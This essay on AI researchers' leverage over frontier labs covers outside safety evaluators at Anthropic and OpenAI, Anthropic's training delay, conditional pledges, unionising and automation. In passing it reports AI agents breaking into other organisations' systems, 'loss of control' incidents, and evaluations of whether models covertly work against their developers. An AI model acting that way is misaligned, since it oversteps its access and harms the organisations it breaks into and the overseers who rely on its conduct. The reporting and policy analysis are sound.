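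Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four groups. Only METR's team at Anthropic has anything close to the access that Amodei and Altman promised.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the company cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and a source said Anthropic had since become more open.

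OpenAI followed on 16 November. The table lists the main arrangements at the two companies. Anthropic was also developing a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
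| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the team can talk to |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
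| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed these projects but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, and none tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main purpose of the evaluators Amodei had proposed. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which raises a question about how independent Goodfire can be.

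One of the main disputes is over assessors' access to employees. If someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages either. She said employees help investigators find their blind spots. An employee who thinks the company is breaking a promise would be unwise to rely on this channel, since the company would learn of the conversation.

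OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to other employees. Apollo can publish what it learns informally if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, and it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because OpenAI still has the final say over much of what the assessors may investigate.

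The three dismissed researchers also criticised the terms. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman, the chief executive, had already publicly promised access like an employee's. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Staff could cite this promise to their managers, but they had no means of making the company honour it.

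Political pressure helps to explain why OpenAI went ahead with the assessments. When it announced them, the company cited its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it and other AI companies signed in September. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit cannot have started the programme, since OpenAI was already finalising contracts in early October, but the company had good reason to show that outsiders were checking its work. Altman made his original promise before the accord, to match a competitor.

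### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said the company would use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment with human values. More than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, were moving to safety projects.

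UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that the delay might grow if the safety work was not far enough along by January. Anthropic had also postponed some launches and the full internal use of one advanced model. It planned to test a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones. Research continued on a smaller scale.

This delay differs from OpenAI's pauses because Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted it. If that is true, it is the best example in 2026 of a company slowing down before trouble occurred. But Anthropic had announced in July that its models had broken into three organisations, and it had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Even without a single emergency in November, the company may have had good security reasons to wait.

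The stock market is another possible influence. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, KTVU reported. Announcing a delay before the sale might have worried buyers. Anthropic announced it eleven days after the listing, when it could no longer affect the price the company received. However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had already said on 5 November that the company would soon announce new steps to strengthen safety and security. His post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), did not mention a delay. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since the shares were up 8 per cent around the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. They may have seen a short delay as prudent, or had other reasons to buy.

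Employees had been asking executives to slow down since at least September, though no staff campaign is known to have demanded this six-week delay. Amodei's decision was consistent with their requests, but he had publicly expressed similar views for months, and outsiders cannot tell whether he would have acted differently if his staff had been less worried.

The delay is also small compared with the speed-up that came before it. METR estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would achieve in a year what used to take it about 21 months. METR's team disagreed about some details. Its data ended in late October, so the estimate cannot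 show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out. The promise to stop is harder to enforce than the old scaling policy, since it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei wrote that nobody should rely solely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he proposed laws that would require testing and limit the speed of development.

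He also described how researchers can influence companies without signing anything. He wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. Once a few candidates had done so, he said, other companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers have more influence by choosing an employer than by petitioning one. But this is only his account, and it makes Anthropic look good. Zvi suspected that some candidates name a safety practice because they think it will help them get the job.

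## Does a refusal matter if someone else will do the work?

A refusal can slow a project even if someone else eventually does the work, because the employer has to find that person and perhaps train them or pay them more. For most jobs the delay is short. A pledge deprives an employer of much labour only if its signatories are a large share of the people who can do the job, so a dozen specialists may have more power than thousands of other employees. Some AI researchers have this power in 2026, but few have promised to use it, and their companies are trying to automate the work it depends on.

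### The replacement argument

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who has a family to support and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research more eagerly.

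If George's colleague is right that someone else will take the job, refusing it seems to make things worse. The laboratory gets a keener chemist, George's family stays poor, and he loses any chance to slow the work from inside. Companies can reason the same way, since a military contract that one AI company turns down may go to a rival with fewer safeguards. Events have often supported this argument. The military replaced the psychologists at Guantánamo within weeks, and other companies took over Project Maven after Google left.

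Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. His refusal may be justified, but it does not stop the laboratory from doing the work.

The argument also depends on assumptions that are sometimes false, namely that the replacement is available at once, equally skilled and no more expensive. It leaves out the job that the replacement gives up. If the keener chemist would otherwise have joined another weapons laboratory, that laboratory is now short of a chemist. The argument also stops being true if enough people reject it. If ten chemists each say that the other nine would do the work, they are right only while the other nine are willing.

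### How much labour does a pledge withdraw?

A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

*labour lost = share who sign × share who keep the pledge × share whom the employer does not replace*

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the estimate works.

| | Sign | Keep the pledge | Not replaced | Labour lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of a company's engineers | 30% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| The 20 people with a rare skill | 60% (12 people) | 75% | 90% | about 40% |

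A petition signed by 30 per cent of a company's engineers would make headlines, but in this example the company loses only 6 per cent of their labour. Managers could probably absorb that by dropping their least important projects. A refusal by the 12 specialists could hold up everything that depends on their skill, even if it never made the news.

Organisers usually try to collect more signatures, but in the first example they could achieve more by making those who refuse harder to replace. Doubling the signatories to 60 per cent of the engineers would raise the loss to 12 per cent. If the company could replace only 10 per cent of those who refused, the loss would be 13.5 per cent with no new signatures.

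Employers can also replace more of the lost staff as time passes. A company that loses 40 per cent of its people with a rare skill in January can raise salaries, recruit from rivals and train other employees, so by December it may have replaced most of them. A refusal by specialists is therefore more likely to delay a decision than to prevent it permanently.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, reasoned in much this way when he tried to stop Google's classified deal with the Pentagon in early 2026. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if about ten people who were hard to replace, or perhaps even one, were ready to leave. He focused on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, but he is not known to have threatened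 to leave, and Google made the deal. Turner wrote afterwards that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), and he later resigned.

Turner's campaign shows that a plan relying on a few stars fails if they decide to stay. The people who are hardest to replace also tend to be senior, so they may feel loyal to the other executives or believe they can do more good in private.

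The *New York Times* reported in March, though, that the brief had added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, which had already dropped one military contract after a staff protest. A customer who fears that a supplier's staff will rebel may choose another supplier before anyone refuses to work.

### Stopping only if others stop

Suppose ten researchers work on a project that worries them. Each would stop if at least six did, but thinks a smaller group would lose their jobs for nothing. If they decide separately, all ten may keep working because none knows what the others would do. By each signing a pledge that takes effect at six signatures, they can find out that they agree and then stop together.

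This works only if the researchers want to stop when the others stop. Axios compared the AI companies' position in July 2026 to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by carrying on, whatever the other side does. Learning that the others are willing to stop doesn't solve the dilemma, because it makes carrying on alone even more tempting. If the last researcher still working could expect a huge bonus, the ten might be in a prisoner's dilemma too, and they would need a way to punish anyone who broke the promise.

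Signatories can also lose their nerve. If exactly six people sign and each has a 70 per cent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all six do so is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, or about 12 per cent. The pledge needs more signatures than the number that must actually stop:

| People who sign | Chance that at least six keep the promise |
|---|---|
| 6 | 12% |
| 7 | 33% |
| 8 | 55% |
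| 9 | 73% |
| 10 | 85% |

These figures assume that each person decides independently. In practice, people would watch each other, so one public defection could lead to several more, while a confident start could keep the group together.

A real conditional pledge suggests that 70 per cent may be optimistic. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had made the same promise. It reached that number in February 2016, but by its own count only about 6,000 people had moved by 2022. Moving house is a bigger upheaval than a few months' unpaid leave, but losing a job at an AI company could cost far more money.

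### A conditional pledge for AI researchers

The May 2026 proposal for such a pledge, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, took some of its inspiration from the biologists who gave up mirror life. It would apply to seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The signatories would not have to resign. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. (American labour law would probably treat the last option as an unprotected partial strike.)

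The project would begin with a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge appealed to the staff. If one did, they could sign it on a secure website with their real names. The organisers would keep the names secret unless enough people signed at every company. Until then, the website would show only totals, such as 27 people at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B".

Secrecy protects people who sign a pledge that never takes effect, but it also weakens the pledge, because signatories can withdraw without anyone knowing. The proposal would allow people to revoke their promise if their circumstances changed. If the number of signatories is public, an employer that sees it rising could offer its staff more money or start training replacements.

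The website would have to check that each signatory works at one of the companies without alerting the employer. The proposal has no real solution to this and concludes that every way of confirming a work email address carries some risk. A single leak could expose everyone who had signed.

Foreign staff would risk more than their jobs. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who loses their job has 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face government attention as well as dismissal.

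The requirement that enough people sign at *every* company is the hardest to meet. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven would reach it would be only 21 per cent. Without the two Chinese companies, the chance would rise to 33 per cent, but American researchers might then refuse to stop while China carried on. Similarly, Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret failed in 1939 because one group in Paris refused to join.

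The length of the pause also matters. A reader of the proposal estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part. A two-month pause might only slightly reduce the leading companies' advantage, but it would give governments very little time to act.

According to the proposal, the pledge would have benefits even if it never took effect. High totals would show that researchers were willing to make a sacrifice, and low totals would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that they were reluctant to act. Both points are reasonable, but a politician could also take low totals as evidence that the people who know AI best are not very worried.

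### What researchers say they would refuse

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys on this question between 16 September and 13 October 2019 and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They wrote to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. They asked for views on three kinds of military research, then asked those who opposed each kind what they would do if their own organisation took it up.

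Fifty-eight per cent of the researchers surveyed strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online.

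A laboratory would be in serious trouble if 31 per cent of its researchers resigned, but the survey answer combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so many of them may never have expected their employer to build a weapon.

Surveys about Pentagon work in general find less opposition. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, asked 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Nearly 40 per cent were neutral and 38 per cent positive, according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey, compared it with another and found that most technology professionals in both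 were willing to do defence work, depending on its final use. A pledge against a specific weapon would therefore probably attract more researchers than a pledge against all military funding.

People also do less than they say they will. About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven, roughly 0.3 per cent of the number who had signed the letter against it. The comparison with the 31 per cent is loose, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and Google gave up the contract before most people had to choose, but the difference is about a hundredfold.

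Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, looked for the same gap among people starting their careers. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, asking first where they had applied for jobs and then about their ethical concerns. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among the six considerations listed. About two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

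The survey told respondents when a company they had applied to was connected with a practice that worried them. Only 55 per cent of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply. Many of the others made the replacement argument, that the company would hire someone else anyway. Some were desperate for work, and one said they would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

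The sample was small and unrepresentative, but respondents seemed to underestimate how many others in their field shared their concerns. Thirty per cent were concerned about their work being used for military purposes, but on average they guessed that only 17 per cent of people in their field felt the same. On privacy, 22 per cent were strongly concerned and guessed that 1 per cent of the field was. If AI researchers underestimate one another in the same way, organisers could persuade more of them to join a conditional pledge by publishing the number willing to sign it.

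It is easier for researchers to want their employer to stop than to promise to stop working themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey did not measure how many would give up their own salary to bring about a pause.

### Should a worried researcher quit?

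Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he urged researchers at AI companies to think about what the next few years would feel like and to follow his lead. Many people who share his fears think he was wrong to leave. They argue that a researcher who quits can no longer raise objections in meetings, warn outsiders about what is happening, or persuade colleagues over lunch.

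A wave of resignations could also make a company less cautious. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers worry a great deal about safety, and half of them leave. If the company replaces those 15 from a pool in which one person in ten is equally worried, it ends up with 16 or 17 worried researchers, so the next safety petition would have about half as many likely supporters.

Almost anyone can make the case for staying, which weakens it. Staff at Google DeepMind can stay because they think Meta would be less careful, staff at OpenAI because they distrust both, and staff at Anthropic because they distrust all three. Every group may be sincere, but they cannot all work for the most careful company. If they all stay for this reason, people who want the race to slow down will be helping it continue.

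Staying can also change the person who stays. Someone with a very large salary, whose friends all work for the same company, has strong reasons to find its latest compromise acceptable. One precaution is to write down in advance, preferably in public, what would make you resign. Another is to save enough money to afford to resign.

A public resignation can reach people whom an internal objection never would. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Sanders already wanted AI regulation, and the hundredth resignation would get much less attention than Coxon's.

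Whether a researcher should stay or leave probably depends on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable, and whose objections are ignored, gives up little influence by leaving. Someone who can delay a release, or who investigates security failures, may do more good by staying. Many researchers could also threaten to leave before doing so. If the threat is believable, they keep their influence for as long as they don't have to carry it out, and the threat is much stronger if several people make it together.

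### The case for organising staff

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that worried employees who decide to stay should organise. He did not say whether staying is better than quitting, and he also offered advice to people who want to resign or blow the whistle. He thinks an informal group would be enough to start, since the legal protection for concerted activity can apply to as few as two employees. He lists several safety demands that are also about working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and the staffing of safety teams. A demand about automation might be the most popular, because AI that can do AI research threatens the researchers' own jobs.

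His most original idea is an agreement between the staffs of rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise do it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built such a model. If they said yes, both staffs could refuse, and neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. This would be a conditional pledge between two groups that already had members, leaders and a way to communicate.

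Alexander also thinks staff organisations could help executives who want to be careful. A company's promise to admit outside evaluators is more believable if its employees can make trouble when managers delay it.

American antitrust law is one obstacle, since companies that agreed to slow down might violate it. Unions have more freedom, because Congress exempted them from much of this law when they pursue their members' interests as workers. But in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that New York electricians had violated antitrust law by joining with manufacturers and contractors to keep other firms' equipment out of the city. If executives quietly encouraged their staffs to make a deal that the companies could not make themselves, a court might see it as a deal between the companies. Alexander accepts that his example may be borderline legal, and that a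 formally recognised union would have more protection than an informal group. He would go ahead anyway, partly because he thinks powerful AI may arrive before the courts decide.

An agreement between the staffs of OpenAI and Anthropic also wouldn't bind other companies. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model the two had given up. He hopes the agreement would become an industry standard or a starting point for governments. That seems plausible for one risky design, which a company can give up while improving its models in other ways. It seems less plausible for a general slowdown, since every month of delay would help competitors that had not agreed to it.

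Organised employees may not use their power for safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed their power by threatening to leave together, but they did so to get their chief executive back.

Few technology workers have organised so far. Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that only 1.3 per cent of workers in American professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with 6 per cent across the private sector. She says the usual explanation is that technology workers are well paid and identify with management, but argues that their belief in technology's benefits can also lead them to act when an employer betrays it. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise in May 2026, the first at a frontier AI company to do so. A further vote was due in December.

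Google has also made organising harder since 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Nolan also said that in 2026 Google could point to similar Pentagon terms accepted by OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so its staff could no longer hope to keep the technology out of the military by changing one company's decision.

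### Is automation shrinking researchers' leverage?

Lovely argues that AI researchers are near the peak of their power. Companies cannot yet train better models without them and pay some of them enormous sums, but they are working on systems that could make researchers unnecessary. Alexander thinks this could start to happen as early as 2027, and urges staff to act soon, whatever they choose to do.

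Ordinary software engineers are already easier to replace. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, Bansal (2026) reported that technology companies had laid off close to 400,000 workers since the start of 2025, more than 150,000 of them in 2026. She attributes only some of these losses to AI, but all of them add to the number of people looking for work. Layoffs can also drive people to organise. Bansal reported that more than 1,600 Meta employees had signed a petition against the company's use of data from their computers to train AI.

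Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

These numbers do not mean that Anthropic could lose 80 per cent, or even 26 per cent, of its researchers without slowing down. Writing code is only part of research, and people still choose the problems, check the results and decide what to try next. Humans supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had contributed. An AI company may also profit from making its products look capable.

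OpenAI's figures have similar limits. The company announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set its research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In an independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

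Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it would reduce the specialists' leverage only moderately. In the earlier example, their refusal removed about 40 per cent of the supply of a rare skill. If AI could do 26 per cent of that work without help, the loss would fall to about 30 per cent. The trend is more worrying for organisers than the current level, because Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

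Automation could make some researchers more powerful for a while. If AI agents did the routine work of hundreds of people, employers would find it harder to do without the few researchers who direct the agents. Those few could also organise more easily than a staff of thousands. But some of them would be responsible for supervising the agents, so if they went on strike, managers would have to either shut the agents down or run them with less supervision. Less supervision would be risky, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.
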